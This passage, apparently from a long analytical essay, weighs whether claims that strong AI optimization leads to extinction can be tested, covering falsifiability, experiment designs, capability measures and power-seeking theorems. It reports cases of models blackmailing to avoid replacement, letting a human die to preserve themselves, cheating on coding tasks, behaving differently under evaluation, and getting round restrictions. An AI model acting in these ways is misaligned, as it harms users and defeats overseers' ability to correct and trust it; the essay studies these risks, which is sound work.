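He did limit his confidence. He told Ngo that if the matter were thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine and leave it there. Where he lacks a detailed theory with a record of correct predictions, he says how things look and stays alert for a "miracle". Earlier in the conversation, he had put the chance that such a miracle would save humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo complained that he did not treat the missing predictions as a warning sign. Even so,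 his concession means that the thesis can't be defended as if it were as well established as a law of physics.

### Engines that seem to beat the limit

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders used thermodynamics to explain why a deep theory can survive a failed prediction. A heat engine produces work from heat that flows from something hot to something cold. The fraction of heat it can convert is at most 1 − T_cold/T_hot (the Carnot limit), with temperatures in kelvin, so an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most half. If an inventor exhibits one that takes in 100 joules of heat and delivers 60 joules of work, physicists will look for a hidden energy source, such as a battery, rather than abandon thermodynamics.

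Evidence can still count against the theory, because this commits physicists to a fallback prediction that the anomaly has a cause they can find. Heat can account for at most 50 of the 60 joules, so a hidden battery has to supply at least 10, and it will run down. Physicists can seal the machine and leave it running. If it still delivers its 60 joules long after any battery of that size would be flat, and they can find no other source, the fallback prediction has failed too and thermodynamics is in doubt.

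Expected utility theory can also yield fallback predictions. Suppose a bacterium can turn substance A into substance B and back again, using energy each way. A cell that uses its resources well shouldn't run both reactions at once without some benefit. If biologists find a cell doing so, a defender of the theory predicts that the cycle has a use they have missed, perhaps letting the cell respond quickly to a change. If a careful search found no use, that would be strong evidence against applying the theory to cells.

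An empty search counts more heavily against a theory if the search was thorough, and it matters less if the theory was already well supported. Suppose a hidden cause exists if the theory is true but not if it is false, and the search finds an existing cause nine times in ten. An empty search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Someone who started at a million to one in favour of thermodynamics is still at 100,000 to one. Someone who gave the target-independence thesis even odds, and relied on the same sort of fallback, falls to 1 to 10, or about 9%. Physicists can treat an odd engine as a puzzle because thermodynamics has so many successes behind it. Defenders of the thesis can use the same method, but their thesis doesn't start with comparable support.

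The anomaly for the thesis would be a system that optimizes very hard and hurts nobody. Suppose the school's agent doubles the test scores and never touches the results file. A defender of the thesis might predict that the agent had no access to the file. Another possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Investigators can check for both. If they rule out every cause the defender named in advance, the defender's prediction has failed, and adding a new cause afterwards shouldn't cancel that failure.

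### Fair repairs and rescues

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such additions. He described a research programme as a core of claims surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses, which its supporters adjust when results conflict with the programme. On his account, an adjustment is progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. A programme degenerates when its supporters adjust it only to account for what others have already found.

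Copernicus is a hard case for this rule. If the Earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers saw no shift, so Copernicus concluded that the stars were much farther away than people supposed. *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, a reply to a critic of Popper, defends him on the ground that nobody knew the distance to the stars, so the first guess deserved no priority. It would even have allowed him to increase the distance another tenfold if better instruments had still found no shift.

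That looks much like raising the danger threshold after every safe result, except that astronomers could have calculated from each new distance how precise their next instrument had to be, since stars ten times as far away shift by a tenth as much. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a shift of about a third of an arcsecond. Astronomers had accepted long before then that the Earth moves, on other evidence, including how well the idea fitted Newton's physics. Until the shift was measured, assuming that the stars were distant had protected the theory from refutation without adding support for it. *Falsificationism Unfalsified* itself concludes that for a time neither Copernicus's theory nor its rival could be tested on the points where they disagreed.

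A defender of the thesis could explain safe test results by evaluation awareness, meaning that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. This is a fair repair if the defender predicts that misbehaviour will rise when developers remove the signs of a test, and counts the result against the thesis if it doesn't. A defender who mentions evaluation awareness only after safe results, and never checks it, is protecting the thesis from the evidence.

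### The charge of November 2025

Barnett and colleagues make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in their essay for Mechanize. They ask for a theory supported by evidence from existing systems, and say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. They argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AI but none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with all this from the start. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response from another reader of the book's critics, accepts the demand for predictions about earlier systems and treats the disagreement among pessimists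 as a reason to be wary of assigning doom a high probability.

The essay criticizes a narrower claim than the thesis. Barnett and colleagues summarize the book as claiming that training methods like today's will produce AIs with alien preferences, which will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The thesis, as Kovarik and colleagues state it, doesn't depend on the training method.

The difference shows up in the essay's main theoretical argument, which disputes the book's comparison of training to natural selection. Natural selection shaped humans without giving them the goal of spreading their genes. Barnett and colleagues answer that it can adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, whereas gradient descent (the standard method of training a network) adjusts every parameter directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning within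 a lifetime than like evolution. They argue that someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". S.K., in a line-by-line reply, objects that societies have also taught people to condemn extramarital sex, with less success.

Suppose Barnett and colleagues are right about this, and the school that trains its agent to raise test scores gets an agent with exactly that goal. This would seriously weaken the book's claim about training but not the thesis, because test scores would still be an imperfect measure of what the school cares about, and more computing power would still help raise them. Good control over targets makes AI safer only if developers can also find a safe target. S.K. in effect falls back on this position, replying to the charge of unfalsifiability that nobody knows of any utility function an AI could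 pursue without disaster. That may be true, but it restates the thesis without offering a way to test it.

### Observed misbehaviour as an answer

Yudkowsky and Soares aren't silent about existing systems. Barnett and colleagues themselves list six kinds of evidence from the book's online appendix:

- Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailing, scheming and writing worms (programs that copy themselves between computers).
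- Several models choosing to let a human die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks.
- xAI's chatbot Grok making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory of alien drives predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and recognisably human, since Hitler was a person. S.K. counters with stranger cases, such as the fixation on spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models developed, and adds that human drives wouldn't be reassuring anyway, given what humans have done.

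The essay is inconsistent in claiming that the alien-drives theory implies nothing about earlier systems while using evidence from those systems against it. If the six cases are better evidence for human drives than for alien ones, as the essay argues, then they count against the theory. Its argument that chatbots seldom turn out to be plotting murder also assumes that the theory can be tested on earlier systems. A fairer complaint is that the theory's supporters cite the MechaHitler episode as confirmation but call friendly behaviour a noisy source of evidence. There may be good reasons to weight the two differently, since developers train models to seem friendly, but friendly behaviour must still carry some weight if bad behaviour counts as evidence.

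The thesis covers human-like targets too, so it hardly matters whether the drives are human or alien. A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement fits instrumental convergence either way. The cheating on coding tasks looks like reward hacking. But the list doesn't compare different strengths of optimization. Six kinds of failure in capable models don't show that less capable ones fail less, or that the failures get worse as optimization gets stronger.

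### Whether an untested end can be a safe bet

Another reply is that a claim can be true even where nobody can test it. As the universe expands, distant galaxies will eventually disappear from view. Astronomers a hundred billion years from now may conclude that theirs is the only galaxy there ever was, and they will have no way to learn that they are wrong. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current science may be in a similar position with extinction by AI.

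The philosopher John Norton, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, objects more generally to using falsifiability to sort good proposals from bad. In his view, evidence supports claims in complicated ways that no single criterion can capture. This is a good reason to keep considering an untestable claim, but not to be confident in it, since even the future astronomers who happened to be right about the other galaxies would only be guessing.

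Defenders also argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can tell when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, about one in a billion billion. A chess fan who can't guess a single move of a top program can still predict that it will beat a human. Both examples are sound, but people trust these predictions because the theory and the program have already passed many tests. About half of a large sample of those atoms should be gone after a minute, and the chess program has won thousands of games. Ngo was asking for similar earlier tests of the thesis.

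### Is the optimist equally untested?

An optimist and a pessimist can both expect AI systems to grow more capable, act more independently and spread through the economy, and disagree only about whether the systems eventually kill everyone. Until then, every observation fits both forecasts equally well, so the optimist's view is as untested as the pessimist's. Some defenders of the pessimists conclude that neither view is more falsifiable than the other. They also point out that pessimists took the prospect of general, agent-like AI seriously when many people dismissed it. This is evidence for the pessimists over the people who dismissed it, but not over an optimist who also expected such AI.

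Critics reply that a claim can be falsifiable even if its negation is not. For example, watching a program run can refute the claim that it will never halt, but cannot refute the claim that it will eventually halt.

The two sides mean different things by "falsifiability", and each is right about the property it has in mind. In Popper's sense, a single claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The pessimists' defenders are instead comparing two claims, to see whether any expected observation is more likely under one than under the other. This relation is symmetric, because an observation that raises the odds of one claim against its rival lowers the rival's odds by the same factor.

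A sceptic who claims that optimizing for test scores is safe at every strength makes a more falsifiable claim, in Popper's sense, than someone who claims only that optimization becomes dangerous in the limit, because one dangerous system optimized for test scores would refute the sceptic. The sceptic deserves some credit for this, but the evidence that refutes the claim could itself be a disaster.

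In practice, it matters more whether people commit to a confident forecast. Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that the next generation of models will cheat less, and a pessimist gives 50%. If the models do cheat less, the odds shift toward the optimist by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If they don't, the odds shift toward the pessimist by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The pessimist can gain a lot from the optimist's mistake, but hasn't made a forecast that could earn much credit by being right. Barnett and colleagues come closer to committing themselves. They argue that models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 became far more controllable because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and patched them, and they expect this process to keep working. If newer models got steadily harder to control, that would be evidence against their view.

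### What each version owes

The limit version need not make predictions about today's systems, because it makes no claim about any particular strength of optimization. For the same reason, no finite record can refute it. Barnett and colleagues are right to call this sort of claim untestable, but it would be wrong to infer that it is false. Ngo's objection is stronger. Anyone who is nearly certain of the limit version must be relying on a theory of how optimizers work, and such a theory should make some correct predictions before optimization becomes that strong. If the theory has no successes of its own, it is reasonable to be much less confident in the limit version, as Yudkowsky's contrast with thermodynamics suggests.

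Defenders of the threshold version should give a number for how strong optimization must be to become dangerous, but they need not predict anything below it. S.K. argues that no known model could survive without humans or take over from them, so a model would gain nothing by trying. That would explain the lack of attempts so far, and it passes Lakatos's test if defenders also predict that attempts will start once models have a realistic chance of success and know it. They would have to define a realistic chance beforehand. The Carnot comparison is most useful here, because a harmless system above the stated strength would be a real anomaly, and defenders could be held to the causes they had already listed when explaining it.

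Defenders of the trend version should make predictions now. It concerns strengths of optimization that people can observe, so the examples of the galaxies and the radioactive atom don't excuse them from predicting. Optimists who expect misbehaviour to fall disagree with them about the next model. Barnett and colleagues' demand for predictions is entirely fair to this version, and researchers can meet it by measuring the same misbehaviour in weaker and stronger systems.

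## What a test must vary and measure

If this year's AI model misbehaves more than last year's, stronger optimization may not be the cause, because developers usually train the new model on different rewards and data. A test of the thesis has to vary both the target and the strength of optimization, each while holding the other fixed. A factorial design does this by trying every combination of the two.

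### Four targets at four strengths

Suppose researchers build a simulated school and let a software agent run its computers. In each run, they give the agent one of four targets: higher test scores, better attendance, a lower heating bill or more punctual buses. They vary the strength of optimization by having the agent generate 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plans before carrying out the one it rates highest for that target. They run each of the 16 combinations 100 times, keeping the agent's permissions and the model that writes the plans the same throughout. Before starting, the researchers define harm as taking control of money, accounts or records that the school did not assign to the agent.

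Here are three invented sets of results. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with harm at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 plans.

| Target | Only strength matters | Only the target matters | The combination matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 2, 10, 20, 40 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 2, 2, 20, 60 |
| Attendance | 2, 10, 20, 40 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Heating bill | 2, 10, 20, 40 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 30 |
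| Punctual buses | 2, 10, 20, 40 | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

If only strength matters, harm rises equally for every target, as expected if the trend version is true. If only the target matters, generating more plans does no extra harm, and the school can make the agent safer by choosing a different target. That result would count against the trend version over the range tested.

If the combination of strength and target matters, strength is dangerous for some targets and harmless for others. Researchers can detect this by comparing the rise in harm for two targets. When the number of plans increases from 1 to 1,000, harm rises by 58 percentage points for test scores and by 0 for attendance, a difference of 58 points. In the other two patterns, the difference is 0 for every pair of targets. Reporting only the average over the four targets would hide this pattern. Average harm rises from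 2% to 23.5%, which looks like support for the thesis even though harm doesn't rise for two of the targets.

The combination pattern also helps show whether the same threshold applies to every target, a question that the post *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* raises. Harm starts to rise at 100 plans for test scores but only at 1,000 for the heating bill, so no level up to 100 is dangerous for both. Attendance and buses may be safe targets, or their thresholds may lie above 1,000.

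Four targets are also too few to support a claim about virtually all targets. Suppose the researchers draw targets at random, using a weighting they chose beforehand, and harm rises for all four. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can conclude only that harm would rise for at least 47% of targets, because if it rose for exactly 47%, the chance of seeing it rise for all four would be about 5%. To conclude that it would rise for at least 95% of targets, they would need to see it rise for 59 targets in a row.

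### Measures of strength

Considering 100 plans might halve the heating bill but barely affect the buses. The agent has then made the same effort on both targets but pushed one of them much further. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) draws this distinction between effort, which depends on how the search works, and power, which an observer can see in its results. Researchers have used or proposed measures of both kinds:

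| Measure | Counts effort or results | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples chosen among | Effort | All 1,000 plans from a bad planner may be bad |
| Reinforcement-learning steps | Effort | Leaves out any search the trained agent does for itself |
| Model size | Effort | A larger model may know more facts without planning better |
| Bits of selection | Results | Depends on what would probably have happened anyway |
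| General capability score | Results | Includes skills that have little to do with the target |
| Length of task completed | Results | Test suites contain few very long tasks |

Bits of selection come closest to measuring strength as defined here, which is how far a process pushes outcomes toward its target. Yudkowsky defines optimization power as log₂(N/K), where N is the number of possible outcomes and K is the number at least as good as the one achieved. If the school has 1,024 possible timetables and the agent finds the 16th best, its optimization power is log₂(1,024/16), or 6 bits. Finding the best would take 10 bits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes bits as the number of times an optimizer can halve the space it is searching. It adds that a training process can use them to choose a highly tuned agent, or the agent can use them to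 choose its actions, so counting training steps captures only the training process's share.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) scores an outcome in bits, based on how probable something at least as good would have been by default. If that probability is one in four, the outcome scores 2 bits. This can give odd results, as a commenter on the post shows by imagining two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits. The measure is useful only if someone can say what would have happened by default, and the commenter thinks working that out is nearly the whole problem. The post also looks for a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but does not find a satisfactory one.

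Measuring strength by results is also a problem because cheating improves the results. If the agent edits the results file to give every pupil full marks, the run counts as both extremely strong and harmful. Strength and harm would then rise together even if strong optimization had no tendency to cause harm. A test can avoid this by measuring strength on separate tasks, or by removing the gains from cheating first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes the second approach. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers look for reward hacks and rescore runs where necessary before they calculate a model's result.

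METR's "time horizon" measures the length of task a model can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, however long the model takes. METR's test tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A threshold in hours therefore has to specify the kind of work.

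General capability scores cover a wider range of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension accounts for about half the variation in the scores. A second, weaker dimension separates models that are good at acting as agents from those that are good at mathematics and vision. The weaker dimension could matter more for this thesis, since a model has to act in the world to seize anything in it. Epoch AI also warns that a score on the index is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

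### When the measures disagree

A small model that picks the best of 1,000 plans is stronger than a large model that writes a single plan if strength means the number of samples, but weaker if it means model size.

Measures of results can also disagree. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI used its index to predict METR's time horizons, and got 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own measurements were about 3.7 hours for Gemini, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude. Suppose someone had claimed that any model with a horizon above four hours is dangerous, and all three had proved harmless. Gemini would be the only counterexample under the index's predictions, but under METR's measurements the counterexamples would be GPT-5.2 and Claude instead.

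The ranking of models can change even within one measure. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons from just before the release of GPT-5. At 50% success, xAI's Grok 4 led with 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of OpenAI's o3 with 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80% success, o3 and Claude Opus 4 led with 20 minutes each. METR fits each model a curve with its own slope, so a model whose success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer can have the longest 50% horizon without having the longest 80% horizon.

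Some of these reversals may be noise. METR (2026), reviewing its own modelling choices, says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives that model's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the stated threshold were 24 hours, nobody could say whether Opus 4.6 had passed it. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

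The gap is even larger in real workplaces. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with the figures OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A model could therefore seem to pass a 40-hour threshold when it can manage only real tasks of about an hour.

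Anyone who states a threshold has to name the measure, the success rate and the set of tasks before the results arrive. A claim about a trend depends less on these choices, because it needs only the direction of change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. But the shape of a trend depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If harm rose steadily with difficulty, a chart with equal spacing for each tenfold increase would show it rising slowly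 at first and then quickly, which might look like a threshold.

For the school experiment, the number of plans is probably the best measure of optimization strength, because the researchers can set it exactly. They should also record how far each target moved, to check whether 1,000 plans produced stronger optimization than 10.

### Measures of danger

Suppose one agent alters its own lesson log in 30 runs out of 100, and each repair costs £10. A second agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 but locks the staff out of the computers in the other, which costs £50,000 to fix. The first agent misbehaves 30 times as often, but the second causes far more damage on average, £500 per run against £3. Someone choosing between them using a study that reports only how often models misbehave would therefore pick the one that does more damage.

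Two other measures matter for the extinction argument. One is damage to third parties. An agent that fakes its log mainly cheats the school that gave it the job, but an agent that takes over a nearby hospital's computers to plan better lessons harms people who had nothing to do with the task. Premise A2 (instrumental convergence) predicts this kind of harm. The other measure is persistence after correction. If the school blocks access to the log and the agent goes back to planning lessons, the restriction worked. If the agent looks for another way in, or waits until nobody is checking, that is evidence for A4, the premise that restrictions fail. Researchers can measure persistence by correcting the agent and counting how often the behaviour returns, including in places they did not mention when correcting it.

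The rate of petty cheating is evidence mostly about A1, the premise that goal specifications are imperfect, which few people dispute. We would expect petty cheating whether or not the thesis is true, because training that rewards a flawed proxy tends to reward cheating. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 10% chance, and thinks a rise in petty cheating has an 80% chance if the thesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, so seeing the rise should increase their probability for the thesis from 10% to only about 13%.

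Researchers also can't infer much about large incidents from the number of small ones unless they know how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more serious. Suppose they record 1,000 incidents that each cost more than £100. If incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, about one of the 1,000 will cost more than £100,000. If they become a hundred times rarer, the expected number is 0.001. Recording the cost of every incident would help to distinguish these cases, but the pattern may not continue up to extinction. For example, an agent might cheat whenever it can get away with it but try to seize power only when it expects to succeed, in which case how often it cheats would be a poor guide to whether it will try to seize power.

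For the same reason, a low rate of petty cheating is only weak reassurance. Measuring the rate of rare disasters directly takes many runs. If none of n independent runs ends in disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance of disaster per run is about 3/n, so the 100 runs in one cell of the school experiment rule out only rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million runs.

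### What a model of the danger has to contain

No number of runs would help if the simulated school had no way to represent the disaster. Kovarik and colleagues went through the extinction argument premise by premise and asked what an environment must contain for someone to evaluate it there. They arrived at five necessary conditions, NC0 to NC4, and a sixth, formal solvability (FS), for anyone who wants rigorous proofs:

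- NC0: The designers must have tried to make the model a reasonably accurate picture of what they are studying. The rules of chess are a good model of a game of chess but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms.
- NC1: The things people care about must not be basic elements of the model. If the agent has two actions labelled "help" and "harm", the difficulty of specifying human values has disappeared.
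- NC2: The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually anything. Gather Town, a virtual environment for conferences, has many parts, but they are inert.
- NC3: Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- NC4: The agent must have at least one way round restrictions. There may be other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly to it, it may be able to copy itself, the restrictions may be part of the environment and so open to tampering, or the environment may work in ways its designers don't know about.
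- FS: A team of outstanding experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not.

Several games meet some of these conditions. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an AI player went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Its designers had not foreseen this, so the game meets NC4 to a limited degree. It fails NC3 because a crash could represent the death of the boat's captain but not of everyone. The strategy game *Diplomacy*, played against clever humans, meets NC4 because the other players negotiate and respond flexibly. The characters in *The Sims* are too inflexible to meet that condition. Kovarik and colleagues also say that a model of the whole Earth built inside *Minecraft* could meet NC1 to NC3 and still fail NC4.

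The simulated school also fails NC3, since nothing that happens in it represents the end of humanity. No run can show extinction, whether or not the thesis is true, so the absence of extinction has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. The experiment can still show whether harm short of extinction depends on the strength of the optimization, its target or both.

### The bind

If the school model included people who can die, walls the agent can take apart and other agents it can persuade, no team could prove which strategy is best for raising test scores. Any model detailed enough to include the danger probably can't be solved. Kovarik and colleagues note that the real world, or a perfect simulation of it, meets every condition except formal solvability.

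An environment that fails only FS could still serve as a testbed for experiments, but to test whether restrictions fail, researchers need restrictions that can fail. If the simulation keeps the agent in by assumption, A4 is false there from the start. If the restrictions are real and the agent is strong enough to get past them, the test itself could cause the disaster. This is why Kovarik and colleagues suggest that extinction by AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods.

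If no model simple enough for proofs could contain the danger, the absence of a mathematical proof that strong optimizers are dangerous is only weak evidence of safety. It is no evidence of danger either, because proofs would be missing whether or not the danger is real. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that every informative model must be too complex. Formal solvability is also a demanding standard. Nobody has solved chess, but people have learned a great deal about it by watching strong programs play.

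### Testing the premises separately

Kovarik and colleagues propose splitting the question into independent parts but don't work out how. One way might be to study each of their four premises separately. For A1, researchers could measure how far a trained agent's target departs from what its designers wanted. For A2, they could give agents many different targets in a small world and count how often they gather resources they were not told to gather. A3 depends partly on how much disruption people can survive, which ecologists and engineers could study without a powerful AI. For A4, researchers could put a harmless token behind a restriction and see how strong an agent has to be to reach it.

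This is the most promising approach, mainly because the argument needs all four premises. If restrictions held against increasingly strong agents in well-designed tests, the argument would be seriously weakened even if the other three premises were well supported. The thesis might still be defensible, but its defenders would need to provide a different argument for it.

Testing two behaviours separately and multiplying their rates can give the wrong chance that a system does both, because the behaviours may not be independent. Suppose half of all future systems are strong and half are weak. Strong ones seek resources 90% of the time and get past restrictions 90% of the time, while for weak ones both figures are 10%. Suppose also that the two behaviours are unrelated within each group. Separate tests on a mixture of systems would find each behaviour in 50% of cases, and multiplying the two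 gives a 25% chance that a system does both. The true figure is 41%, because the same systems tend to do both. Multiplying can also overestimate the chance. An agent that can edit its own score may have less reason to gather resources, although Kovarik and colleagues point out that it might still have reason to protect itself and run more copies.

Researchers could avoid the error in this example by testing every premise at the same strength, on the same measure. They would then multiply 90% by 90% for strong systems and 10% by 10% for weak ones. This would not be enough if one behaviour makes the other easier, for instance if an agent uses the computing power it has gathered to find a way past a restriction. Researchers would then have to test the two premises together, in an environment with spare computers to take and a harmless token to reach.

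## Power-seeking and resource acquisition in trained agents

If A2, the instrumental-convergence premise, is true, agents trained for different jobs should tend to resist shutdown and gather resources. If the trend version is also true, they should do so more often, or cause more harm by doing so, as optimization gets stronger. Researchers have studied the premise by proving theorems about ideal agents and by observing what trained agents write and do.

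### Why most rewards favour staying on

Suppose the school's agent has finished its lesson plans and can either switch itself off permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it can settle permanently into marking, planning or writing to parents. Its designers assign rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 per hour to these four outcomes, in one of 24 possible orders. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will choose the outcome with a reward of 4. That outcome is "off" in only 6 of the 24 orders, so in the other 18, or 75%, the agent does best to keep running. With 999 activities instead of three, "off" would be best in only one order in a thousand. Even an agent with no fear of being switched off would usually keep running, because running leads to more outcomes that might have the highest reward.

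*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward, and its next state depends only on its current state, its action and perhaps chance. In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a junction where it can shut down, go left or go right. The right-hand branch has two states where the agent can stay indefinitely. The left-hand branch also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them. It has to leave the other at once, so it can collect that state's reward at most every second step.

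Each state on the left can be paired with one on the right. If left is the best choice under some assignment of rewards, swapping the rewards within each pair gives an assignment under which right is best, so left can't be best under a majority of assignments. Right is best more often than left because a high reward is worth less in the state that the agent must keep leaving.

A similar count applies to shutdown. The agent can stay in four states: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. Shutdown has the highest reward of the four in a quarter of the possible orders. The remaining left-hand state can only make running more attractive, so at most a quarter of the assignments favour shutdown and at least three quarters favour avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves this three-quarters bound, where Turner and colleagues had proved at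 least half. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is an average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A right-hand state where the agent can stay or move to its neighbour has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

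The result depends on the discount factor γ. An agent with γ = 0 maximizes only its next reward, and if rewards are random it is as likely to go left as right. This agrees with Grace's observation that short-term targets give an agent little reason to gather resources.

The theorems describe only optimal policies, the ones that collect as much reward as possible. They don't include strength of optimization as a variable, so they bear most directly on the limit version of the claim. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when those policies are superhuman, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

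The count also gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling. A school that wants its agent to switch off at night, for example, can put a high reward on being off. The theorems don't solve this weighting problem in the phrase "virtually any target", but they do suggest an experiment on learned policies. Researchers could train many agents in one small world, each on a different shuffle, and check whether the share that avoids shutdown approaches the calculated share as training goes on.

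### When power predicts a choice

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves similar results without assuming that the agent collects rewards step by step. The agent maximizes expected utility by choosing between options that lead to different probabilities of final outcomes. Nobody knows which outcomes it prefers, so any utility is as likely to belong to one outcome as to another. Tarsney assumes only that the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes.

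On this account, an option gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of outcome probabilities available. If option A allows everything option B allows and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose A. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. If A widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose A, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

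In practice, an agent usually has to give up some possibilities to gain others. For example, a traveller who will be sent to one of four cities at random might be offered either a veto or a loaded ticket. The veto rules out one city of the traveller's choice and leaves an equal chance of visiting each of the other three. The ticket gives a one-half chance of visiting a chosen city and a one-sixth chance of visiting each of the others. Someone who would enjoy any city but one should take the veto, which guarantees a good trip, because the ticket leaves a one-sixth chance of the bad city. Someone who would enjoy only one city should take the ticket, which raises the chance of going there from the veto's one-third to one-half.

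Neither the veto nor the ticket gives more power in a sense that predicts every agent's choice. Tarsney uses a general form of this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what every agent would choose. Whether a random agent would choose the veto or the ticket depends on agents' goals, specifically on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

He thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. Such power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by seeking it. Instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many competing powers, like the present one.

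One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anything the others suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

Under this theory, a school agent that doesn't seek power is weak evidence either way if the most it could gain is slightly more access to the timetable. A better test would put an agent in a small simulated world where it could easily gain control of nearly everything that matters to its goal. If agents with many different goals regularly did not take control, their behavior would fit the theory poorly.

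### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a correct theorem about power would leave most of the case for catastrophe unproved. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: several things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
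- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent can find power useful and still refuse to do the harm needed to get it. The argument that power-seeking would lead to human extinction requires agents willing to do enormous harm for power, and he finds no good argument that a wide range of agents would be.

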